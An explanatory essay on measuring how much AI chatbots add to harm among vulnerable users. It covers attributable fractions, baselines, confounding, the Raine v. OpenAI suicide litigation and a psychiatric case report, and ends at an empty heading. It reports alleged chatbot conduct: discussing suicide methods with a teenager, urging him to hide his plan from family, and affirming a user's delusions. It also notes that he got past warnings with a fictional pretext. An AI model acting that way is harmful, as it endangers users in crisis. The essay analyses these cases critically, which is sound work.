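# Measuring how much AI assistants add to harm among already vulnerable users

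## What it means for an assistant to add to a harm

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best known. People use assistants for work and schoolwork, and many also turn to them for company or for advice when they are in trouble. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of how common this is, ranging from 2% to 24%.

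Some people who used an assistant heavily have become psychotic, harmed themselves or died by suicide. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, usually with delusions or hallucinations. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. Many of the people in reported cases were already ill or at risk of illness before the heavy use began. How much the assistant added to the harm is a question for epidemiology, the study of how often illness occurs in populations and what changes the rate.

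In an invented case, a 24-year-old woman has slept badly for months and has begun to suspect that strangers are sending her signals. She talks to an assistant for four hours a night, and its replies mostly agree with her. In the spring she is hospitalized with psychosis. To know what the assistant added, we would have to know what would have happened that spring without it. But no one can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed in the same circumstances, as Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*. Epidemiologists therefore compare groups to try to estimate a counterfactual baseline, which is how often the harm would have occurred in the same people without the assistant, or with some stated alternative to it.

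The number of users who die by suicide does not show how much an assistant adds to harm unless it is compared with a baseline. Fortune (2025) reported an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, estimated that roughly 1,500 ChatGPT users die by suicide each week, assuming that about 15,000 people do so worldwide and 10% of them use ChatGPT. But if a tenth of the world's people use ChatGPT, one would expect a tenth of the deaths to be among them even if it had no effect on anybody. Estimating an effect would require the true share of users among those who died and the share among similar people who lived. Platformer cites figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American charity, that nearly a quarter of Americans have a mental illness in any year and that 12.6% of those aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. At such rates, any service with hundreds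 of millions of users will have a great many users in crisis, whatever its effect on them.

### Who was already at risk

A user has a pre-existing vulnerability if their risk of the harm was already raised before the use in question began. The vulnerability may be a diagnosed condition, an emerging illness that has not yet been diagnosed, or a latent predisposition that has produced no symptoms.

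Diagnoses are the easiest sign of vulnerability to count, but they miss many vulnerable people. In the 2022 American data in *Surveillance for Violent Deaths*, 48.9% of people who died by suicide and whose circumstances were known had a current diagnosed mental health problem. The share is lower among young people. In *Youth Suicide and Preceding Mental Health Diagnosis*, 24,192 of 40,618 people aged 10 to 24 who died by suicide, about 60%, had no documented diagnosis, though some of them were surely ill.

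Emerging illness can go undiagnosed for a long time. In *Can We Detect the Undetected?*, Inns, Gill and colleagues (2025) searched the psychiatric records of 1,545 people in south London who went on to have a first episode of psychosis. The local specialist service for finding people at high risk had missed 92.3% of them, yet about 86% of the missed patients already had a psychotic symptom recorded in their notes. These early symptoms lasted 18 months on average, not counting the final six months before onset, which the researchers excluded because diagnoses tend to come late. All these patients had been in contact with mental health services, and people who had never sought help would be even harder to spot.

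Latent vulnerability can be estimated only from risk markers. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) lists the established markers for psychosis, including genetic predisposition, childhood trauma, cannabis use, disrupted sleep, social isolation and a habit of jumping to conclusions. Many people have several of these markers and never develop psychosis.

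In a case report, "no history of mental illness" means that nobody recorded one. The same limit applies to the survey in *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, for which the psychiatrist Scott Alexander questioned 4,156 readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He could classify 60 cases of apparent AI psychosis among respondents and people close to them. In 19 the person already had a psychotic illness, in another 19 there were major risk factors such as drug use, and in 16 the person had picked up odd ideas without seeming psychotic. Only 6 had become fully psychotic with no known risk factor. This suggests that vulnerability is common among the cases. But "no known risk factor" meant only that the respondent had not mentioned one, and a friend is unlikely to detect an illness that a specialist service misses nine times in ten.

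### The measures, with a worked example

Every number in this example is invented. In a population of 100,000 people, 10% are vulnerable. Heavy users of an assistant make up 20% of the vulnerable group and 20% of everyone else. Without heavy use, the yearly risk of the harm is 2% for a vulnerable person and 0.1% for anyone else. Heavy use multiplies both risks by 1.5.

| Group | People | Cases expected without heavy use | Actual cases | Excess |
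|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, heavy users | 2,000 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Vulnerable, not heavy users | 8,000 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Not vulnerable, heavy users | 18,000 | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Not vulnerable, not heavy users | 72,000 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 290 | 319 | 29 |

Of the year's 319 cases, 87 are heavy users of the assistant. The assistant added 29 of these cases, because the other 58 heavy users would have come to harm anyway. A newspaper could still truthfully report that 87 people used the assistant heavily and came to harm.

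The risk ratio (RR) is the risk among exposed people, here the heavy users, divided by the risk among the unexposed. Heavy users have a risk of 87 in 20,000, or 0.435%, and the rest have a risk of 232 in 80,000, or 0.29%, so the ratio is 1.5. The risk difference is the first risk minus the second, which is 0.145 percentage points, or 1.45 extra cases a year per 1,000 heavy users.

The result of this arithmetic is an effect of the assistant only if some conditions hold, and Igelström and colleagues set out the usual four. The groups must be exchangeable, meaning that the heavy users would have had the same risk as the others if they had not been heavy users. Every kind of person in the comparison must have had some chance of being in either group. The exposure must be reasonably well defined, which is doubtful when "heavy use" covers both homework help and a nightly conversation about persecution,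 on models that change every few months. One person's use must not alter another person's risk, a condition that fails if users draw their friends into a shared belief. Calculating a risk difference also requires the number of users at risk, which case reports alone cannot provide, however many there are.

The attributable fraction is the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure. If R₁ is the risk with heavy use and R₀ is the risk without it, the fraction is (R₁ − R₀)/R₁, which equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio R₁/R₀. With a ratio of 1.5, the fraction is 0.5/1.5, or 33%, which matches 29 excess cases out of 87. The formula has the same requirements as the risk ratio. It also applies only if the exposure raises the risk, since a ratio below 1 would give a negative fraction.

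The population attributable fraction is the same excess as a share of all cases, among both exposed and unexposed people. If a proportion p of the population is exposed, the average risk is R₀ × (1 + p(RR − 1)), of which R₀ × p(RR − 1) is excess. Dividing the excess by the average risk gives p(RR − 1)/(1 + p(RR − 1)). When p is 0.2, the fraction is 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%, which is 29 out of 319 cases.

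Mansournia and Altman (2018), in *Population attributable fraction*, define the same quantity more simply as (O − E)/O, where O is the number of cases that occurred and E is the number expected with no exposure. In their historical example, Richard Doll used a British study from the early 1950s to compare 11,189 lung cancer deaths with the 1,875 expected without smoking, which makes 83% attributable to smoking. The formula with p gives the wrong answer if heavy use of assistants is more common among vulnerable users, as it may well be. For such cases they give the formula c × (1 − 1/RR), where c is the proportion of heavy users among the cases and RR is the risk ratio adjusted for vulnerability. In the example, c is 87/319, and the answer is again 9.1%.

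Any population fraction depends on two further assumptions. The first is that removing the exposure doesn't change people's other risks, which would be false if some people who gave up the assistant started drinking instead. The second is that the exposure is removed completely, which hardly ever happens. Mansournia and Altman recommend the generalised impact fraction for partial changes. In the example, if half of the heavy users in each group cut back, there would be between 14 and 15 fewer cases, about 4.5% of the total.

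### Compared with what?

So far we have compared heavy use with whatever the other 80,000 people do with their evenings. Other comparisons are possible, and the estimate of added harm depends on which one we choose. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2006) argues that the population attributable fraction means little as a measure of preventable harm unless we specify the intervention that would lower the exposed group's risk. Her example is obesity, where persuading people to eat better and offering them liposuction might remove the same weight but would not save the same number of lives.

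The same applies to assistants. A government ban, a retrained model and a parent taking away a phone all reduce exposure, but each leaves the user in a different situation. The table holds the 20,000 heavy users and their 87 cases fixed and varies only what the users would have done instead, using invented multipliers.

| What the heavy users would have done instead | Multiplier on baseline risk | Cases among the 20,000 | Cases the assistant adds |
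|---|---|---|---|
| Lived as the other 80,000 do | 1.0 | 58 | 29 |
| Typed the same worries into a search engine | 1.1 | 64 | 23 |
| Used an assistant with better safeguards | 1.2 | 70 | 17 |
| Talked regularly to a person able to help | 0.8 | 46 | 41 |
| Joined an online forum whose members share the delusion | 1.8 | 104 | 17 fewer |

The same product and the same 87 cases can therefore count as a serious hazard or a mild protection, depending on which row of the table is used. People who argue about whether chatbots "cause" psychosis often have different rows in mind. Sam Altman was using the row with the better assistant when he said of the 1,500 deaths that "maybe we could have said something better". A grieving family may be thinking of the row with the person able to help.

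The comparison with human company also depends on who the user would otherwise talk to. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the chatbot with a clinician trained to challenge distorted beliefs gently, and with relatives who may offer correction. Alexander instead compares chatbot use to *folie à deux*, the rare condition in which an isolated person takes on the delusion of the one person they live with. Dohnány and colleagues think an assistant differs from both a human partner and social media because it is built to act like a companion but gives way too readily when challenged, and because a user who dislikes its manner can start again.

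The estimate of added harm depends on how exposure is defined. Levine notes that a broader definition will usually raise the attributable fraction while lowering the risk per exposed person. At the extreme, one could report that 100% of breast cancer is attributable to being over 15. "Heavy use" has no agreed definition, and survey results differ with the measure chosen. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026), Buck and Maheux surveyed 952 Americans aged 18 to 25 and compared those with high and low scores on a screening questionnaire for psychosis risk. Among the 846 who had ever used generative AI, high scorers had 2.56 times the odds of using it several times a day (22.0% did, compared with 9.9% of low scorers). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. High scorers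 also had 1.70 times the odds of having used it that day, but there was no clear difference between the groups for sessions of more than half an hour.

### Ratios, differences and the people worth protecting

Effect modification means that the size of an exposure's effect differs between groups. In the worked example, heavy use has the same effect in both groups on the ratio scale, raising the risk by half. On the difference scale, its effect is twenty times as large among vulnerable people, with 10 extra cases a year per 1,000 heavy users, compared with 0.5 per 1,000 among other heavy users.

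Both answers are correct. Igelström and colleagues observe that when the exposure and the other factor both cause the outcome, effect modification must appear on at least one of the two scales. The standard example in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for researchers, resembles the present problem. It pairs an inherited vulnerability, the clotting mutation factor V Leiden, with a product people choose to use, the contraceptive pill. Each raises the risk of a clot in the veins, and researchers have to decide which scale to use to judge their combined effect.

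For protecting people, the difference in risk is the scale to use. If a company could turn heavy users back into ordinary ones, it would prevent one case a year for every 100 vulnerable users it reached and one for every 2,000 others. Of the 29 excess cases, 20 fall among the 2,000 vulnerable heavy users, who are 2% of the population. The ratio doesn't show this concentration, because it is 1.5 in both groups. Ratios can even mislead. If heavy use added 1 case per 1,000 in both groups, the ratio would be 1.05 for the vulnerable and 2 for everyone else, and a reader who saw only ratios would conclude that heavy use posed little danger to the vulnerable.

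*Annual Research Review*, a review of developmental disorders, accepts that the additive scale is the standard one for public health, but argues that multiplying is the right model for some questions of mechanism, where early risk factors first create a vulnerable group and later ones then act on it. That seems a fair reason to use ratios for those questions, but researchers tend to report them whatever the question. In *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of randomised trials, 45 of 52 articles reported effect modification only on the relative scale.

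The example may also understate the harm to vulnerable users by applying one multiplier to everyone. Dohnány and colleagues expect people with mental illness to be more susceptible. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, and socially anxious people may come to prefer a companion that cannot reject them and so lose the human contact that would test their ideas. If the multiplier for vulnerable users were 2 instead of 1.5, their excess would double from 20 cases to 40. However, this expectation is inferred from known biases, and testing it would require measuring the risk separately in each group.

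### Shares that add up to more than the whole

Sixty vulnerable heavy users came to harm. Without the assistant there would have been 40 cases, so the assistant's attributable fraction is 20/60, or 33%. With the same heavy use but no vulnerability, the risk would be 0.15%, or 3 cases among 2,000 people, so the vulnerability's attributable fraction is 57/60, or 95%. The two fractions add up to 128%.

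There would have been 2 cases with neither cause present, 3 with heavy use alone, and 40 with vulnerability alone. On the simplest reading, then, 2 of the 60 cases needed neither cause, 1 needed only heavy use, 38 needed only vulnerability, and 19 needed both. Those 19 correctly count towards both fractions, because removing either cause would have prevented them. Removing both causes would have prevented 58 of the 60 cases, or 97%.

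Epidemiologists describe this with the sufficient-component cause model, which Kenneth Rothman introduced to the field in 1976. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together bring about the outcome, and calls each condition a component cause. One person's psychosis might need an inherited liability, several weeks of poor sleep, isolation, and a conversation partner who confirms each new suspicion. If any one of these were missing, this set of causes would not produce the illness. Another person may become psychotic through a set of causes that doesn't include a chatbot. Because causes act jointly, Levine warns that the fractions attributed to separate causes will usually add up to more than 100%, and she agrees with the statistician Oscar Kempthorne that attempts to divide up causation among joint causes are meaningless.

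The assistant's share of cases can't be found by subtracting the share that trace back to prior vulnerability from 100%. In the example, 95% of cases trace back to prior vulnerability, but the assistant's share is 33%, not the maximum of 5% that subtraction would suggest. A person's existing illness is a reason to expect a high baseline, but it doesn't show that the assistant added little, and it may be part of how the assistant caused harm.

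### Harm brought forward and harm prevented

The 29 excess cases are the people who would not have been harmed that year without the assistant. An assistant might also trigger a psychosis in March that would otherwise have begun in October. That person is a case either way, so the excess count leaves them out. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) separates excess cases, which would not have occurred in the period without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played some causal part. Every excess case is also etiologic, but the excess count may omit many etiologic cases.

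Their example is a group of soldiers exposed to radiation, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, 6 of them in the last five. If the radiation brought every case forward by five years, it contributed to all 24, but only the last 6 would have fallen outside the 20 years without it. Alternatively, the radiation may have caused 6 cases and had nothing to do with the other 18. The excess fraction is 25% in both scenarios, while the etiologic fraction is 100% in the first and 25% in the second. Even with a perfect comparison group, distinguishing the two scenarios would require knowledge of the biology.

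Nobody has that kind of knowledge about chatbots and psychosis. In the worked example, the assistant could have played a part in anywhere from 29 to all 87 of the cases among heavy users, which is one reason not to read 33% as the probability that it caused a particular person's illness. The excess also depends on the length of follow-up. In a study covering one calendar year, an onset brought forward from October to March adds nothing to the excess, while one brought forward from the following February to November counts as a full case. Psychosis that begins at 19 instead of 21 can keep someone from finishing their education, but a study with long enough follow-up would count no excess case.

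The assistant also prevents some cases of harm. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users describe benefits, including fewer suicidal thoughts. Suzuki sorts people into four types by what would happen to them with and without an exposure. "Doomed" people come to harm either way, "immune" people in neither case, "causal" people only if exposed, and "preventive" people only if unexposed. Comparing groups shows only the difference between the numbers of causal and preventive people. In the example, the 20 excess cases among vulnerable heavy users might be 20 people harmed and nobody helped, or 35 harmed and 15 helped.

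The balance can also be zero. Suppose that in another invented population of 2,000 vulnerable heavy users, the assistant persuades 15 people to get help who would otherwise have come to harm, and causes a crisis for 15 others who would have avoided one. There are 40 cases with the assistant, the same number as there would have been without it. The risk ratio is 1 and the risk difference is 0, even though the assistant changed the outcome for 30 people. In Suzuki's hypothetical cohort, the exposure harms more people than it protects. It accounts for 8.5% of all cases on balance, but 42.4% of the cases are people who would have been spared without it. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* gives this cancelling out as one reason an excess fraction is not a count of the people an exposure harmed.

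When the assistant lowers risk overall, the corresponding measure is the prevented fraction, 1 − RR. If heavy use multiplied risk by 0.8, the 58 expected cases among heavy users would fall to about 46, and the assistant would have prevented 20% of them. Mansournia and Altman describe a related measure, the preventable fraction, which is the share of all cases that would disappear if the whole population took up a protective exposure. Prevented harms, including deaths, are not reported or recorded, so collections of cases will always lean towards harm, even if the assistant does more good than harm.

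### How the comparison goes wrong

Confounding occurs when a third factor raises both the use of an assistant and the risk of harm. Loneliness is an obvious candidate, since it can lead people to use a chatbot and harms them whether or not they do. Researchers can adjust only for the confounders they have measured, and the figures from south London and from young people's suicides suggest that a great deal of vulnerability appears in no record.

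Reverse causation means that the emerging illness leads to the heavy use. A person in the early stages of psychosis may turn to an assistant at three in the morning with an idea that friends are tired of hearing about. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability drives intensive use, which then makes the condition worse, so causation would run both ways. Buck and Maheux questioned their young adults only once, so their figure of 2.56 is consistent with assistant use raising psychosis risk, psychosis risk raising use, or a common cause of both. If early symptoms can last a year and a half or more, use has to be measured before they begin, because measuring it before the diagnosis would not settle which came first.

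Ascertainment, the way cases are noticed and recorded, is biased when using an assistant changes the chance that a case is recorded. Relatives and lawyers can find chatbot transcripts, but a conversation with a friend who said the same things leaves no record. Clinicians who have read about AI psychosis are more likely to ask about it and write down the answer, so the number of recorded cases can rise even if the number of people falling ill does not. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) list this bias among the limits of their hospital count in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. The bias can also make an assistant look safer than it is, if many patients hide their chatbot use or are never asked about it and so are recorded as non-users.

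## One death in court and one patient in hospital

Unlike epidemiologists, who compare groups, a jury has to decide whether an assistant caused one person's death, and a psychiatrist has to decide what made one patient ill. They can sometimes read every message the person exchanged with the assistant, so they may know far more about the case than any survey could record, but they can't observe what would have happened if the person hadn't used it.

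### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. Their fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, drafted.

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about anxiety and emptiness, and he told it that the thought of suicide calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people "find solace in imagining an 'escape hatch'". When he wrote that he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

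The family alleges that ChatGPT discussed methods with him from January 2025, continued to do so after he uploaded photographs of injuries from an attempt, and offered to draft a suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. By the family's count, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day in April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

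His parents also blame two decisions by OpenAI. ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced the refusal with an instruction to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the family's side says these allegations change its legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct.

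If the family is right about these decisions, the case has a well-defined baseline, which is the same boy using the same model with the old refusal still in place. Asking whether he would have lived in that case is narrower than asking whether he would have lived if chatbots did not exist. The alternatives to the chatbot also differ by allegation. He might have found information about methods through a search engine, but it would not have urged him to hide his plan from his family.

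### What OpenAI answers

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT he had shown several risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, including recurring suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's lawyers counted more than 100 times that ChatGPT directed him to crisis services or to people he trusted. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that they also said he told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored.

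The company also blames Adam's own conduct. Its terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid all users to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company claims in its filing that others failed "to respond to his obvious signs of distress". His parents reply that he easily got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was "building a character".

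Both sides are choosing extracts from the same conversations. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family's original complaint quoted selectively, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. By mid-December the family had decided to keep only part of them sealed. Extracts can prove that an exchange took place, but they are weak evidence of how typical it was.

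The earlier suicidal thoughts matter most for the baseline. They raise it, but it remains far below certainty. About one in eight Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, and fewer than 20 in every 100,000 people of that age die by suicide in a year. Even if all those deaths occurred among people with such thoughts, fewer than two in a thousand of them would die each year. Adam's risk was surely much higher by the spring of 2025. However, an attempt after months of heavy use can't count as a pre-existing vulnerability, because the assistant may have contributed to it.

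The hundred referrals are weaker evidence than they appear. If Adam was having 300 chats a day by April, the referrals were a small part of what he read, and their number does not show whether any of them changed what he did. His remark that people had ignored him bears on what he would have had in place of ChatGPT. If it was accurate, talking to a person able to help may not have been a realistic alternative. But he made the remark to ChatGPT, which his parents allege was drawing him away from them.

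### The suits as of December 2026

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. OpenAI expected more suits to follow, and in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) it asked readers to reserve judgment until the facts came out in court.

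More suits followed, and 33 were coordinated as of 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

The people in these and related suits differ widely in how vulnerable they were beforehand. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, describe him as healthy, with no history of mental health issues, and report that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death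 (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

Mathias's lack of a documented diagnosis doesn't show that his risk was low before he started, since about 60% of the young Americans in the suicide study described earlier had none either.

### What a jury would have to find

The basic legal test of causation, called the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. It applies the epidemiologist's counterfactual to one person. In a civil case, the plaintiff only has to show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

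California juries must usually decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning a factor that a reasonable person would think contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It need not be the only cause. In most cases the but-for test still applies, because conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is when separate causes were each enough to produce the harm, as when two fires meet and burn down a house that either would have destroyed.

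A defendant must also take the victim as found. Under this "thin-skull rule", someone whose light blow kills a man with an unusually thin skull is liable for his death, even though most people would have survived the blow. So OpenAI cannot defend itself by showing only that Adam was vulnerable. His vulnerability does help the company if it means he would probably have died anyway. In the worked example, 60 vulnerable heavy users came to harm, and 40 of them would have done so without the assistant. The rule protects the claims of the other 20 but does not help the 40, and a court could not tell from the totals who was in which group.

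Courts have often treated suicide as the victim's own independent act, which makes it harder to hold someone else liable. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that someone who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable for a resulting suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it. The court set a harder test for negligence, which depends on whether the person could still understand and control the act. The Raines therefore have a reason to allege intent.

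### The doubling rule

Lawyers usually apply studies of groups to an individual through the probability of causation, which is the chance that the exposure caused the harm in a particular exposed person. Courts have often set this probability equal to the attributable fraction, (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio. The fraction reaches 50% when the risk ratio is 2, so by this measure a ratio above 2 makes causation "more likely than not".

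The best-known example is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*. In 1995 a federal appeals court, applying California law, required families suing over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin to show that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The families lost because they could not show this.

The rule is crude when applied to the invented population. The risk ratio there is 1.5 and the attributable fraction is 33%, so all 87 heavy users who came to harm would lose their cases, including the 29 who would have been fine without the assistant. If the ratio were 2.1, every harmed heavy user would win, although 48% of them would have come to harm anyway. A court can make the rule less crude by considering facts about the individual, and a jury that has read Adam's messages knows much more about him than that he was a heavy user.

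Greenland and Robins object, more fundamentally, that the formula counts only excess cases. In their leukaemia example, it gives each of the 24 soldiers who fell ill a 25% probability of causation, so all of them would lose in court. But if the radiation made all 24 fall ill sooner, the true probability was 100%.

The attributable fraction is therefore a minimum for the probability of causation. If the studies are sound, a ratio above 2 shows that causation is more likely than not, while a ratio of 1.5 shows only that the probability is between 33% and 100%. A plaintiff with only a ratio of 1.5 has not proved the case, but a defendant is wrong to say that the ratio disproves it. Narrowing the range requires knowing how the harm comes about or knowing details of the case.

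Causing a death or illness to happen earlier also matters in law. Every wrongful death is an example, since everyone dies eventually. If an illness was coming anyway, the claim is limited to the time lost and any other harm from the early onset.

The doubling rule also works against the people the thin-skull rule is meant to protect. In the earlier illustration, heavy use adds 1 case per 1,000 in both groups. An ordinary user's claim, with a ratio of 2, would be exactly at the threshold, while a vulnerable user's, with a ratio of 1.05, would be far below it. A court that insists on doubling will tend to reject claims from the most vulnerable plaintiffs, even when the assistant harms just as many of them.

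The ratio must also compare risks of harm. Buck and Maheux's figure of 2.56 is a ratio of the odds of frequent chatbot use, so it does not meet the threshold, even though the number is high enough.

### A patient in San Francisco

In *You're Not Crazy*, psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) describe a 26-year-old medical professional they call Ms. A (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025). They had her chat logs, her medical history and information from two hospital admissions. Ms. A had depression, an anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), for which she took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the stimulant methylphenidate. She had never been psychotic or manic. She knew how language models worked from her studies and her job, but had not used a chatbot before.

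After 36 hours on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o for routine tasks and to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She spent another sleepless night pressing it to "unlock" information about him and telling it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could not replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of him online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she became more convinced that he was waiting for her, it wrote: "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

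A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, tapered the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and had long conversations with it about a relationship. ChatGPT was by then running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after her first admission, she lost sleep because of air travel. Her delusions about her brother returned, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She went back to hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days.

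The chat log suggests that ChatGPT contributed to her first episode rather than merely featuring in it. People with psychosis have long believed that the television was sending them messages, but ChatGPT actually replied to her. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions. They also list her other risk factors: a mood disorder, a prescribed stimulant, lost sleep and what she called a longstanding tendency to magical thinking. She left hospital the first time with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis", and bipolar disorder still had to be ruled out. Pierre and colleagues think her two admissions fit either a brief psychotic disorder or a psychotic mania driven partly by lack of sleep.

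The order of events doesn't show whether the chatbot caused her illness. She had already lost a night's sleep before she opened ChatGPT, so an episode may have been starting when she first went looking for her brother. The conversation then kept her up for another night, so it could have been both a symptom of the illness and a cause. In López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, Karthik Sarma, who co-wrote the report on her case, describes three possibilities. The first is that heavy chatbot use is a symptom, like the many showers a patient might take when becoming manic, which don't cause the mania. The second is that chatbot use precipitates psychosis in people who would never have had it, and the third is that it makes a predisposed person ill sooner or more severely. Greenland and Robins found that the excess count misses cases where the illness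 comes sooner.

### Scoring the case like a drug reaction

Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient face a similar problem. They have a standard set of questions: whether the reaction followed the drug within a plausible time, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug, whether it came back when the patient took it again, and whether something else could explain it. A reaction that comes back is the most persuasive evidence, because a coincidence is unlikely to happen twice.

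Ms. A used ChatGPT and became psychotic, stopped and recovered, then started again and relapsed. This sequence resembles such a test, but several other things changed at the same times.

| | Before the first admission | In hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Intensive use of GPT-4o | Apparently stopped | Extensive use of GPT-5 |
| Sleep | Two nights lost | Sleep medication as needed | Limited by air travel |
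| Methylphenidate | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Psychosis | Present | Cleared | Returned |

Every row follows the same pattern, so the relapse can't be used to separate ChatGPT's effect from those of the stimulant, the antidepressant, the lost sleep or the lack of an antipsychotic. Her exposure to the chatbot also differed between the two episodes. Pierre and colleagues note that her second set of delusions arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which they take as support for the view that the chatbot's part was coincidental. It seems equally possible that GPT-4o had already helped to build a belief that no longer needed encouragement. She resumed using ChatGPT for part of the three months between admissions without a recorded relapse, which is weak evidence that the chatbot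 was not enough by itself, though the same is true of the stimulant.

The Naranjo scale, which Cláudio Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981, turns the standard questions into a score. It has ten questions and runs from −4 to 13. A score of 9 or more makes a drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Pierre and colleagues did not use it, and the scores below are only an illustration. The table omits four questions, on placebo, blood levels, dose and earlier reactions, which score 0 because the information is missing. In the strict column, changes that coincided with changes in medication earn no points.

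| Question | ChatGPT, generous | ChatGPT, strict | Methylphenidate, generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Did the reaction follow the exposure? | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Did it improve on withdrawal? | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Did it return on re-exposure? | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Does objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | +1 | +1 |
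| Total | 5, probable | 2, possible | 6, probable |

Whether the rating is "probable" or "possible" depends entirely on how much weight the recovery and the relapse are given. Methylphenidate, scored just as generously, rates slightly higher than ChatGPT as a likely cause, because psychosis is a rare but recognised side effect of stimulants. The scale can rate two exposures as probable causes of one illness, and both ratings could be right, since the illness may have required both. But if her relapse counts as evidence that ChatGPT contributed, it also counts as evidence that the stimulant did.

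The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs its drug-safety database, use categories instead of points. A reaction is "probable" only if other drugs or an underlying disease are unlikely to explain it, and "certain" only if they can't explain it. It is "possible" if the timing is plausible but something else could also explain it. Ms. A's psychosis is "possible", and the log, though striking, isn't enough to rate it higher.

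Testing the chatbot's effect would require keeping her medication and sleep constant and changing only her chatbot use, but no doctor could ethically try to make her psychotic again. It is easier to imagine her continuing to use ChatGPT while staying on cariprazine, off the stimulant and well rested. If she remained well, that would suggest that the chatbot alone was not sufficient to cause her psychosis, though it could still have contributed the first time.

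### A mania with an obvious cause

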